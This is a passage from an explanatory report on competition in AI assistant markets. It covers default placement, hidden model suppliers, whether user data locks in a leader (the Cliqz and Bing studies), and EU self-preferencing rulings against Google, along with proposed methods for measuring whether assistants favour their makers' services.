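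In September 2026 the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they gave no reasons and that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding either way. OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the Texas court refused because the settlement wasn't relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The case has therefore produced no ruling on whether a phone maker may favour one outside assistant.

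On iOS 26, ChatGPT was the only outside assistant that people could use in place of Apple's own models. Apple planned to add Claude, Gemini and others in iOS 27 through a feature called Extensions, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026).

### Whether the lesson from search carries over

ChatGPT is the best evidence that an AI assistant can reach users without being a default. It became popular as a website and an app, even though Google had Android, Chrome and the most popular search engine in the world. Judge Mehta noted that by September 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they had previously looked for through search. Trying an assistant is also easy, because an iPhone user can install ChatGPT and Claude and keep Siri without changing any setting. It is less clear how many people regularly use more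 than one.

But ChatGPT grew under unusually good conditions. When it appeared in 2022, the default was a search engine or an older voice assistant, and neither could draft a letter or explain a contract clause, so users could easily see the difference. The assistants that now come with a phone can do these things too. Mehta found that Google's models had no distinct advantage over rivals' in factuality and other benchmarks, which he took as a sign of healthy competition. It also means users have less reason to leave whichever assistant they already have, so placement should matter more as assistants become more alike in quality.

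Misjudgments like the one about Bing may also be harder to correct with assistants. Someone comparing two pages of links can open a few and see which were useful. To compare two written answers about a drug interaction, she would have to ask both assistants the same question and then find out which was right. If both answers are fluent, she may learn very little from trying the rival.

Defaults may also matter more for some questions than for others. Someone who opens Claude to work through a tax problem may still ask their phone's built-in assistant how long cooked rice keeps. Inattention seems likely to matter most for quick questions like this and for unrequested summaries. This is partly guesswork, since nobody seems to have repeated the search experiment with assistants. The evidence shows that people will go out of their way for an assistant that is obviously better than what they have,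 but not that they would do so for one that is slightly better.

### Suppliers the user never sees

An iPhone user knows that she is talking to Siri and can open something else, but she can't keep Siri and replace its underlying model. She also can't tell from Siri's name that Google was involved in it. If a choice screen offered Siri, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, two of the four apparent alternatives would be based on Google's models.

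Joux (2026) reports in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* that Gemini is now on both Android phones and iPhones, though on iPhones it is a white-label product, meaning it is sold under Apple's brand. European iPhones are an exception because they lack Siri AI. A default search engine mattered only if the user didn't change it, whereas a user can deliberately choose Apple's assistant over Google's and still depend partly on Google.

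How much this affects the answers depends on how much of Gemini remains in Siri. Apple fine-tunes the models and has a say in which sources Siri uses. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Apple pays several news publishers from a pool, which is divided according to how much Siri AI uses each publisher's reporting. Apple's training could change Siri's tone, its caution and what it declines to discuss, but it seems less likely to correct every error Gemini learned from its training text. So if Siri and Gemini agree about an obscure fact, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. No published tests appear to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

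AI models can also reach users inside ordinary apps. Apple tells developers in *What's new in iOS 27* that they can build on its own models, on Claude or Gemini, or on any other provider's model that meets a technical standard. Someone chatting with a travel app may not know which company's model is recommending a hotel.

Hidden model suppliers are in some ways less troubling for competition than search defaults. Unlike many people with a default search engine, Apple pays attention to its choice and can test every model on the market. If a better one appeared, Apple could switch once its contract allowed, and all of Siri's users would move without changing a setting. But this doesn't help a user who wants a second, independent opinion, because she needs to know which company's model supplied the first.

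### Agents and connected accounts

Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching search engines costs almost nothing, 0.4 cents a fortnight. Switching could be harder with agents, assistants that carry out tasks in accounts the user has connected, such as email, a calendar or an online shop. To change agents, the user has to connect those accounts again and decide what the new agent may do in each.

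Suppose this takes half an hour, which the user values at $10, and she expects to keep the new agent for two years. The cost is then about 19 cents a fortnight, nearly fifty times the figure for search. That is still small compared with the roughly $3 that the median Chrome user would have wanted in return for using Bing for two weeks, so she could still switch to a clearly better agent, though she might not for one that was only a little better. The calculation also leaves out her unease about giving a second company access to her email and bank card.

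Connections between services can also weaken a device maker's power over its users. According to The Decoder, people who use ChatGPT in WhatsApp can link it to their ChatGPT account, so that it can use what OpenAI already has about them and keep their message history in sync. They then have much the same assistant on any phone, so they depend less on the phone's maker but have more to lose by leaving OpenAI.

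If agents develop that way, the most important placement may be during the setup of a new phone, when the preinstalled assistant offers to connect the owner's email and calendar in a few taps. If a choice screen appeared a year later, switching would require her to connect them again with a company she hadn't tried.

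## Whether user data locks in the leader

Google's default contracts brought it user data as well as advertising revenue. In Hovenkamp's model, that data can turn a small advantage from a default into a large one, but only if the data feedback loop is strong. The findings of two careful studies of its strength appear to conflict.

### How the loop works in search

Suppose a thousand people search for "jaguar top speed". Most skip the first result, a car dealer's page, and click the second, which is about the animal. The search engine uses those clicks to move the animal page to the top. The next people to search find what they want a little faster, so they are a little more likely to come back, and their clicks improve the ranking further.

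User data adds little for popular queries. An engine can soon identify the page people want when they type "facebook", and another million clicks improve the result almost not at all. But a large engine might receive a search for a discontinued dishwasher's error code once a month, while a small one might never have received it before and would have to guess the best result from the text of the pages. Rare queries matter because there are so many of them. An engine with few users could match Google on every common query and still give people poor results several times a day.

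The loop may also discourage investment. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small engine spends heavily on a better product, the leader can copy it at lower cost and win back its users. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small engine, so the leader has little need to innovate either.

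### An experiment on a small search engine

Google differs from a small search engine in its algorithm, index and budget as well as its data, so comparing the two can't show how much the data matters. Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small privacy-oriented search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same queries through the same algorithm and index with twelve different amounts of user data, from all it had down to 0.1 percent of it.

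Cliqz's software recorded the queries during one week of searches by its German users on any search engine. The researchers sorted the queries by popularity into five groups and drew 1,000 from each. The top 0.2 percent of queries averaged 72 searches each that week and made up 11 percent of traffic. Queries in the two least popular groups averaged 1.2 searches or fewer but made up 74 percent of traffic.

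Cliqz removed data by reducing its click counts proportionally and rounding down. If users had clicked a page ten times after a given query, the algorithm received five clicks at 50 percent of the data, one at 10 percent and none at 1 percent.

Two research assistants and 563 people recruited online then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries from Google, Bing and Cliqz at five of its data levels. The scale ran from 1 ("completely dissatisfied, as if no results") to 7 ("completely satisfied"). About four people rated each set of results, without knowing which engine had produced it.

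For popular queries, the ratings stopped improving once Cliqz had about 20 percent of its data. For rare queries they were much lower, and they were still rising when Cliqz used everything it had. The supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* also counts how often Cliqz found nothing at all:

| Share of its user data Cliqz used | Queries with no results (of 493) | Of these, rare queries |
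|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 195 |
| 10% | 64 | 54 |
| 20% | 42 | 36 |
| 50% | 28 | 27 |
| 100% | 16 | 15 |

Google and Bing returned results for all 493 queries. The researchers gave each empty page the lowest score, but the pattern in the ratings remains without those pages.

Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets, which would probably have made it worse. But the experiment rounds click counts down, so a page with a single recorded click disappears when any data is removed, whereas removing half the clicks at random would leave it in place half the time. Since rare queries have few clicks, the rounding may exaggerate how steeply the quality of their results was still rising with more data.

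The raters found Cliqz about as good as Google on popular queries. On rare ones, Cliqz was much worse, while Google's quality fell only slightly. The experiment shows that data accounts for some of that gap, but a better algorithm or index could account for the rest. Nobody knows whether Google's data would have let Cliqz catch up. Cliqz announced its closure two days after the experiment.

### What Bing's logs show

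Allcott and colleagues asked how much Google's data would help Bing. They took 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in Bing's logs for a year and followed them through the next year to see whether the results improved as searches accumulated. They measured the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

One difficulty is that early searchers differ from later ones. When a story breaks, the first people to search for it want to read about it, while later ones may only check a date without clicking on anything. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that came with a change in the top result. This works if extra data affects clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and their order.

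The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of the data added about 0.6 percentage points. Bing's average rate was 23.5 percent. The researchers assumed that Google had 4.28 times as much data, slightly more than two doublings. With that much data, Bing's rate would rise to 24.8 percent, or about one more click on the top result in every 78 searches.

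The assumed ratio looks low, since Google's share of the American desktop market was about eight times Bing's. But eight times the data is only three doublings, which on the same curve would bring the rate to about 25.4 percent.

Adding 1,000 searches to Bing's data for every query would raise its rate to 25.0 percent, slightly above the rate it would reach with 4.28 times as much data. Most of the gain would come from rare queries, because 1,000 more searches would greatly expand the data on a query searched ten times but add almost nothing to the data on one searched a million times.

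Allcott and colleagues added this curve to their model of the search market. The feedback loop increased the effect of any change in market share by only about 1 percent, because more data improved the results only slightly and people hardly responded to better results. For instance, making Bing the default everywhere cut Google's share to 50.1 percent without the loop and 50.0 percent with it. If people respond to quality as strongly as the experiment's margin of error allows, the loop lowers Google's share to 49.5 percent. They call this analysis more speculative than the rest.

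### Why the results differ

The two studies may cover different parts of the same curve. Going from 1 percent of Cliqz's data to all of it means doubling it nearly seven times, while going from Bing's data to Google's means doubling it two or three times. The Bing estimates imply that the first 5,000 searches for a query raise its click-through rate by about 6 points. Both studies therefore suggest that an engine with almost no data on a query is at a serious disadvantage, and that Bing has data on far more queries than Cliqz did.

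The studies also define rare queries differently. A query that appeared once in a week among Cliqz's users could be fairly common on Google. At Bing, queries entered fewer than 100 times in a year made up 38.7 percent of searches, which is still a large share but well below the 74 percent in the Cliqz data.

The measures of quality have different weaknesses. The click-through rate counts a search as a failure if the user finds the answer in the third link, and as a success if the user clicks a disappointing top link. Klein and colleagues' raters could judge all five links but had to guess what a stranger meant by the query.

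Assumptions in both studies could affect their results. Allcott and colleagues extrapolate from new queries to established ones. Their main estimate also ignores what Bing can learn about one query from similar ones, though allowing for this raises the gain only from 1.29 to 1.49 points. Cliqz's algorithm did use similar queries, but it had no chance to adapt to having less data. Both datasets end before February 2023, when Bing added a version of ChatGPT. Language models may since have reduced the need for click data by using more of the information in the wording of a rare query.

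Together, the studies suggest that a lack of user data is a serious obstacle for a newcomer starting from almost nothing, but a much weaker explanation of why Bing trails Google.

### Learning across users and within one user

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways a product can improve with use. In across-user learning, the company uses data from many customers to improve the product for all of them, as when one person's click on a search result improves the results for the next owner of the same dishwasher. In within-user learning, the product improves for one customer as that customer uses it. For example, a recipe app that learns a user is vegan becomes more useful to her but not to anyone else.

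Hagiu's (2024) slides, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, explain why the difference between across-user and within-user learning matters for competition. Across-user learning gives the company with the most customers a better product. Within-user learning gives each customer more reason to stay the longer they use the product, even if a rival's product is better for new customers.

Neither is quite an ordinary network effect, in which a product is valuable because other people use it. A seller can't profitably leave Craigslist, the classified advertising site, until the buyers do, but someone can leave Google without persuading anyone else to come. In *Data-enabled learning*, published by the economics consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright warn that treating either as an ordinary network effect leads to exaggerated claims of lock-in.

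Search relies mainly on across-user learning. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Krafft and others, which found that Google's results in Germany varied a good deal by region but rarely by person. People who leave Google therefore give up little personalization, which is consistent with the negligible switching cost that Allcott and colleagues estimated. An assistant can know much more about its user, so learning about each individual could matter more. The several kinds of data it collects work in different ways.

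### Conversations used for training

A click shows only which result someone chose, but people in a chat often explain what was wrong with the answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5 percent of their messages, users retried a request and gave some feedback, such as a correction or clarification. Only 1.25 percent of messages were praise.

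Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used these messages to train a small version of Meta's Llama model. When a user had complained about an answer, the model used the complaint to rewrite it and was then trained to prefer the rewritten version. This made the model better at following instructions and at tailoring answers to individual users. In a separate test, training on simulated users' comments about mistakes in mathematical solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

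Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of users' feedback improved performance on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspected that the way researchers measured improvement was part of the problem. They asked models to improve answers that real users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the flaw in 89 percent of cases with the complaint and 70 percent without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. But when only the answer written with the complaint fixed the flaw, an automated judge often preferred the other answer. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore underestimate the value of feedback.

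A model would be expected to do better after being told what was wrong, and this experiment didn't test whether the improvement would last. The success rates for real conversations are also approximate, because the automated check behind them agreed only weakly with a human annotator. Turning a complaint into a permanent improvement is harder. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

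Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to classify which complaints should affect the answer that everyone gets, and 47.9 percent did. The rest were like a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan, which is useful to remember about her but shouldn't change the recipe other people get. So about half of this feedback could help improve answers for other users, and much of the rest is useful only for the person who gave it.

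Training on conversations can therefore improve an assistant for everyone, but it does little to stop any one user from switching. The larger model's 70 percent success rate without feedback also suggests that conversations become less valuable as models get better at finding their own mistakes. They may keep their value, though, if the mistakes that remain are ones only users can point out.

The benefits of user data don't always stay with the company whose assistant people were using. The Meta researchers improved a Llama model with messages that people had written to ChatGPT. They discarded ChatGPT's replies and had Llama write new ones. But rivals can't download OpenAI's private logs.

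Rivals can also train a model on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. If users' corrections have improved those answers, some of the improvement should pass to the new model, though how much is unclear. Some developers encourage distillation. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2026 article by Abbott and Marar from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, cites Mark Zuckerberg's recommendation of Meta's largest open Llama model for distilling smaller ones. But distillation can't reproduce what an assistant remembers about a particular person.

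### Ratings and retrieval logs

Assistants also collect ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or a choice between two answers. Hagiu treats these as design features that can strengthen a feedback loop. Search engines get clear signals from ordinary use, whereas the makers of many other products have to ask users for feedback.

Users' ratings can improve an assistant for everyone without making it harder for anyone to switch to a rival. A rival with few users can also pay people to compare answers, although Jin and colleagues argue that paid annotators work in artificial situations and express their own tastes. Ratings are a poor guide to factual accuracy because users often can't tell whether a fluent answer is right, so a company could have far more ratings than its rivals and still offer an assistant that is no more accurate.

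A grounded assistant's retrieval logs record what it searched for, which pages it fetched and used, and which links the reader opened. These logs are the closest equivalent to a search engine's click-and-query data. They should help assistants of any size, especially on obscure questions, but if the Cliqz result carries over, small assistants would be hurt most by not having them.

People who read an AI assistant's written answers rarely click links, so its logs mostly show which pages the model chose, not which ones people found useful. On the other hand, a language model can recognise when two differently worded questions mean the same thing, so it may learn more from similar questions than Bing did. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and nobody seems to have published an estimate comparable to the one from Bing's logs.

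### Memory

Many assistants keep a memory of the user, such as saved facts or a summary of past conversations, and use it when writing new answers. This within-user learning does not improve answers for other people unless the developer also trains on the memory, but it can make it harder for the user to switch to another assistant.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival assistant is worth 50 cents a fortnight more to a new user, and that each fortnight of use makes an assistant worth 5 cents a fortnight more to its user. After ten fortnights, or about five months, someone who switched would find the rival no better on the first day than their old assistant. After a year, the rival would seem clearly worse to them, though it would still be the better choice for a new user.

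She might still gain from switching in the long run. If memory stops adding value after a year or so, the rival's memory of her will eventually be as useful as the old assistant's, and the rival has the better model. But she will get worse answers until then, and the benefit is easy to overlook. Hagiu suggests that users may be especially short-sighted about this kind of learning because it happens "under the hood".

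How much an assistant's memory is worth depends on what it contains. Jin and colleagues found that about 85 percent of 5,000 WildChat users preferred a serious tone and only 5 percent a casual one, so a good default would suit most people. Users were more divided over length, with 50 percent preferring expansive answers and 36 percent concise ones, but a user can tell a new assistant that preference in one sentence. Repeating her medical history or two years of decisions about a building project would take much longer.

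Memory may be fairly easy to move. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarize each user's history in a short, plain-language description that any other assistant could read. If developers let people see and export such a description, switching could become much easier. Switching would still be difficult for someone whose useful history is spread over hundreds of long conversations, and she might not want to give all of them to a second company.

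Businesses may have more trouble switching. Hagiu's example is ChatGPT Enterprise, where a customised model improves as a company's employees use it, without passing what it learns to OpenAI's general model. A written summary would not carry over what the model has learned through training. Hagiu also asks whether a right to take the data elsewhere should cover only what employees typed or also the assistant's replies. A competitor would learn more from both, but OpenAI could object that the replies are its own work.

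### Does ChatGPT's rise refute the theory?

Those who doubt that data locks in a leader often point to ChatGPT. According to *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, a 2024 article from the International Center for Law & Economics, Google and Meta should have dominated chatbots if data were decisive. Google had its search logs, and Meta had arguably the world's largest database of real chats and had worked on chatbots for years. OpenAI, a much smaller company, beat them both. Google had itself overtaken Yahoo despite having fewer users and less data.

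ICLE's more basic objection is that companies use data to improve their products, so calling data a barrier to entry comes close to calling every improvement a barrier. Abbott and Marar add that newcomers can buy data, collect it from the web or generate it artificially, and that nobody values a model for the number of other people who use it. They report that by November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, which had given OpenAI a commanding lead the year before.

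*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that looking at one product at a time misses the problem. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 platforms, and it can use what it learns from one to improve the others at little extra cost. Its terms of service also bar competitors from training on YouTube videos. The company that runs an assistant also controls the new data people create by using it. Radsch thinks dominance is more likely when learning across users and learning about each user reinforce each other.

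User data could help lock in an assistant such as Gemini. Google could use data from its other products to improve Gemini for everyone, and could personalise it for someone whose email Google has handled for fifteen years. A new assistant would start with neither advantage, though a user could reduce Google's advantage in personalisation by connecting her email account to the new assistant.

Rules that stop companies from combining data across services would limit this advantage. In *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, Ribera Martínez (2026) objects that regulators designed these rules for older platforms, and that in AI markets they conflict with how language models work and may hold back innovation.

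ChatGPT's success is good evidence against the claim that whoever has the most data from existing products will win the next market. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI can now be displaced, because a newcomer today has to compete with companies that already have a large store of chatbot conversations. OpenAI entered without one.

The 17 laboratories are better evidence on that point. They overtook GPT-4 even though ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot and OpenAI kept collecting more conversations. OpenAI was also improving its models, so the laboratories had not necessarily caught up with its newest ones. But whatever OpenAI learned from its users did not stop them from reaching a standard that had recently been far ahead of the field. In assistants, across-user learning looks like an advantage that rivals can overcome.

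An assistant's memory of its user is harder to dismiss as a source of lock-in, because it takes time to build. In 2024 few people had years of personal history with any assistant, so the success of new models then doesn't show that people will easily leave their assistant now. The next release of a clearly better rival model would offer a test. If memory locks people in, users with long histories should switch more slowly than recent users who ask similar questions. Long-standing users may also stay because they like the product more, so the comparison would be most convincing if some of them, chosen at random, could take their memory with them.

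## Self-preferencing, from ranked links to written answers

Default placement and user data help a company become the one people ask, and self-preferencing affects how it then answers. If the company runs a shopping or travel service as well as a search engine, it can send people to its own service even when a rival's would suit them better. Google did this for years on a results page that anyone could inspect, yet the European Commission took more than six years to reach a decision against it.

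### The Google Shopping case

A comparison shopping service collects offers from online shops so that people can compare prices in one place. Google brought its own, Froogle, to Europe in 2004, when several rivals were already established. It did badly, and in 2006 someone at Google wrote in an internal document that "Froogle simply doesn't work", according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017).

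From 2008, Google used its search engine to promote its own shopping service. It showed the service's results in a box with pictures, at or near the top of the page. Rival services could appear only as ordinary blue links, which Google's adjustment algorithms, including one called Panda, could push down. The box was exempt from these algorithms, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024). For example, a rule that marks down pages with little original text would hurt any site that mostly reprints shops' listings, but it would not affect Google's box, even though Google's service reprinted listings too.

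The Commission objected because Google treated its own service differently from its rivals' services. It had no objection to the ranking criteria themselves, or to Google promoting shopping results it considered relevant.

The Commission also had to show that a result's position affected how many clicks it got. On desktop computers, about 35% of clicks on ordinary results went to the top result and about 1% to the first result on page two. The highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, even though the page itself was the same, so relevance alone could not explain why people clicked the top result.

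After the practice began, traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany. Traffic to certain rivals fell suddenly after the demotions, by 85 percent in the United Kingdom and by up to 92 percent in Germany. The growth figures are weaker evidence, because Google's service had started small and online shopping was growing anyway. The sudden falls are stronger evidence because the Commission found no other cause for them, although it chose which examples to cite and some rivals later recovered part of their traffic.

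Losing visitors also made the rival services worse. Shops prefer to list products where many people will see them, so a service that loses visitors tends to lose shops, which makes it less useful to its remaining visitors.

### Why the judges found it unlawful

Google argued that it had no duty to help its competitors. EU law makes a dominant company open its infrastructure to rivals only in narrow circumstances, for instance when they cannot do business without it. The judges answered that this rule is for companies that refuse access, but Google had let rival services onto its results page on worse terms than its own services, according to the judgment on BAILII.

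Google also argued that it had merely improved its search engine, and that the Commission had inferred an abuse from the harm to rivals. The judges agreed that favouring one's own service isn't always an abuse, but found that the prominent box combined with the demotions was unlawful discrimination because of how this market worked. Comparison services depended on visits from Google and could not replace lost visits through apps, adverts or other search engines. Users looked mainly at the first three to five results and assumed that the most visible ones were the most relevant.

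Finally, Google argued that it could not display other companies' product results as reliably as its own. The judges treated this as a dispute about facts, which they don't normally reopen on appeal.

The ruling is of limited use to someone with a complaint about an AI assistant. A travel site, for example, would first have to show that the assistant's maker was dominant in some market, and then that the site could not replace the visitors it had lost. That will be difficult while people can choose between several assistants.

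Unequal treatment would also be harder to prove. Google applied particular algorithms to its rivals but not to its own box. A language model might recommend its maker's products more often without anyone having written a rule, perhaps because of the text its developers chose for training, so an investigator might find no exemption like the one Google gave its box. The lack of a rule would not necessarily excuse the company, since the judges based their reasoning on how Google treated the two sets of results, not on its motives.

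### The July 2026 decision

Article 6(5) of the DMA forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own services more favourably than similar third-party services, so the European Commission did not need evidence of lost traffic. Its 23 July decision on Google Search, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers much more than shopping.

*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) lists the services that the Commission found Google had favoured. Six help people buy or find something: products, flights, trains, lodging, local places and Google Maps. The other three provide translations, sports results and games, such as solitaire, which people can play on the results page.

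For each service, the Commission asked whether it was distinct from search, whether similar third-party services also appeared in the results, and whether Google treated its own service better.

Deciding what is distinct from search is hard because every search engine has to present its results somehow. The Commission started from the legal definition of a search engine as a service that lets people query, in principle, all websites. A panel on the results page counts as a separate service if people can use it to filter and compare offers with the aim of buying, or to do something unrelated to searching, such as playing a game.

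A panel also counts as separate if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources instead of searching the web. Google takes its sports results mostly from data it licenses from a particular group of suppliers. The Commission therefore treated the sports panel as a separate service, competing with sites that Google ranks as ordinary links, such as that of the French newspaper L'Équipe.

The €460 million fine was about 0.13 percent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The order to stop probably matters more. Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). The deadline was 21 September.

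### Google's objections

Alphabet had maintained since March 2024 that its existing changes to Google Search were enough to comply. After the decision, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act* that the company was having to remove features Europeans love, such as instant prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. He blamed "a small group of self-serving complainants".

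The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner disputed an earlier version of this argument in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). He said that the DMA doesn't require Google to remove direct links to hotels or airlines, and that Google chose to do so to set those businesses against comparison sites. The order lets Google either remove its hotel panel or keep it and include rival services on equal terms. In February 2026 Google was preparing to test prominent places for rival services.

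Google has some evidence that its changes made search worse. In a survey of 5,000 European consumers by the research firm Nextrade, 60 percent said they had to search longer than before the DMA. Mirai, a hotel technology company, found that hotels in countries covered by the DMA lost 30 percent of their clicks and 36 percent of their direct bookings compared with hotels elsewhere.

Both figures describe the design Google chose, so they don't show that equal treatment has to make search worse. But the hotel figures show that Google's competitors and other businesses can have opposing interests. A comparison site gains if Google stops sending people straight to a hotel's own website, while the hotel may have to pay the site a commission for the same guest. An order that helps Google's rivals can therefore hurt other businesses, depending on how Google carries it out.

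### Whether the ban covers AI summaries

Rijo reports that the finding does not cover AI Overviews, which are not among the nine services. The European Commission took note of Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chatbot-like tab in Google Search, and said that talks would continue. In the European Publishers Council's *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026), the publishers prematurely welcomed the application of the non-discrimination principle to both products.

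Google announced in March 2025 that more than a billion people use AI Overviews, according to Gadget Hacks.

The Commission's test gives no clear answer on written answers like AI Overviews. An AI Overview explaining how vaccines work draws on the web at large, and the reader can't use it to book or play anything, so Google could argue that it is just another way of presenting search results. A summary of Lisbon hotels that lets the reader filter offers and go on to book looks much more like the panels in the July decision, as does an answer that Google writes mostly from licensed data.

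The test also requires the results to include something similar from third parties. A newspaper's article about vaccines appears in them, but it isn't obvious that one article is similar to a summary of ten.

The DMA's definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and applies even where a company presents only one result, so its ban on self-preferencing could cover written answers. But the ban binds only designated services, and the Gemini app isn't one of them.

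Publishers object that Google's AI Overviews sit above their links. A flight comparison site might object instead to an overview's contents, if it recommended only Google Flights. Moving the overview to the bottom of the page would satisfy the publishers but would still leave the flight site out of the answer.

### One question, several places to favour

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the best way to fly from Porto to Kraków, and the company behind the assistant also runs a flight comparison service. The company could favour that service at several points.

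| Step | What favouring might look like | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving sources | The assistant looks up fares only in the company's own database | Very little, unless the assistant displays its searches |
| Citing sources | It uses a rival's guide to cheap routes but links to the company's page | How often it links to each company's sites |
| Naming a product | It suggests the company's service first and describes it more warmly | The order and wording across many answers |
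| Leaving things out | It omits a cheaper flight that only a rival lists | The gap between the answer and a full list of fares |
| Booking | The agent uses the company's own checkout | Which tool it calls, but not which others it could have called |

Self-preferencing doesn't require a false statement. An answer could quote a genuine fare and link to a real page, yet leave out a flight that costs half as much from an airport an hour away. But an omission isn't always suspicious, since a four-sentence answer can't mention twenty booking sites and most people wouldn't want it to.

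A shopping service that Google had demoted could search for itself and count the pages until it appeared. A travel site that an assistant leaves out can't do this, because it has no position in the answer. It might appear in tomorrow's answer, or in the answer to someone who worded the question differently, so it can learn almost nothing from a single search. It needs to collect many answers and compare them with a baseline.

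### How to measure favouring

One method uses paired prompts that differ in a single detail. A tester could ask the assistant to choose between two booking services, one of which belongs to the assistant's maker. In the first prompt, the maker's service has lower fees and the other has better refunds. In the second, she swaps the names. If the assistant keeps recommending the same name, the name is influencing its choice. The test is cleanest with invented details, because the assistant may know of real differences between the services, but invented details also make the prompts less like what users ask.

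Counting an assistant's sources and recommendations works with ordinary questions, but its maker's service may come up often simply because it is popular or good. Putting the same questions to other assistants gives a baseline. In a made-up example, Gemini names Google Flights first in 60 percent of its answers, while other assistants do so in 40 percent of theirs. Popularity could explain the 40 percent but not easily the extra 20 points. The other companies might be playing down a competitor, though, so the best comparison is with an assistant whose maker has no stake in travel.

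Such tests need many answers because an assistant's answers vary. With 100 answers from each assistant, a tester would usually detect a gap of 20 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gap as reliably would take about 1,500 from each. The tester should also vary the wording and the cities, since results from one prompt may not apply to others.

Some flight requests have a right answer. If the tester asks for the cheapest fare with no more than one stop, they can collect the fares on sale at that moment and see how much more the recommended one costs. Suppose that, on the same routes, the recommended fare averages €4 above the cheapest when an agent uses an outside booking tool and €12 above it when the agent uses the company's own. The company's tool then costs users an extra €8 a booking on average, whether or not anyone intended it. Testers can't do the same calculation for a question like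 "Which newspaper should I read?", because people disagree about what a good answer would be.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a way to examine the steps that outsiders can't see. Companies whose models other businesses depend on would have to keep records of which tools the model could have chosen, which it chose, and whether commercial relationships affected the choice. Auditors could compare these records with independent measures of quality, without needing the model's private reasoning or users' personal data.

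Besanson and Celani also worry about favouring that never appears in an answer. A company may sell access to its model to a travel app while running its own travel product. If it gave the app slower or less reliable service, users might decide that the app was bad and move to the company's product. Besanson and Celani suggest flagging differences of more than about 15 percent in the slowest response times, or in how often the model refuses requests, if they persist over a seven-day window without an objective reason. One innocent reason could be that the company's own product runs in the same data centre as the model and so gets faster replies.

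Their essay proposes these tests but reports no results from any assistant. It makes a good case that favouring is possible and hard to notice, but doesn't show how common favouring is.

### Adverts and shopping

Search engines put adverts in separate slots with a label such as "Sponsored". Assistants now carry adverts too. By July 2026, companies advertising in ChatGPT could stop their adverts from appearing in particular places or to particular audiences, according to the marketing agency Anicca.

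A label works well enough for an advert beside an answer, but it would work badly if an airline could pay for a more favourable description inside the answer, because the reader would need to know which words the payment had changed. EU consumer law already requires traders to disclose clearly any payment for a higher ranking in search results. That rule could plausibly cover an assistant's reply to a question about what to buy. But it concerns payments, and a company can recommend its own flight service without paying anyone.

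Accurate labels also do not prevent self-preferencing, because Google can label every advert correctly and still keep the best space on the page for a box it controls. From 2013 Google's shopping box in Europe contained only paid adverts from shops, but the Commission still treated the box as part of Google's own comparison service. Its 2026 decision also covers the panel of paid product adverts.

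Companies have a further incentive to skew results when their agents make purchases. A company that earns a commission on each booking makes more money when its agent chooses sellers that pay higher commissions or uses the company's own checkout. As in Hovenkamp's model, the company can skew its results more when users are unlikely to leave, and an agent that already has access to their email and bank card may be hard to leave. Subscriptions might weaken this incentive, because a company that depends on monthly fees has more to lose if users stop trusting its advice, but they don't remove it, since the company can collect both a fee from the user and a commission from the seller.

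### Answers built from publishers' work

Google's shopping rivals wanted more visits from its results page. Many publishers now want this too, and they also object that Google uses their articles to write answers that compete with those articles for readers.

The Commission opened an antitrust investigation into this in December 2025. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*, it is concerned that Google may have used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately, and without letting them refuse this use while staying in Google Search. It has a similar concern about Google training its models on YouTube videos.

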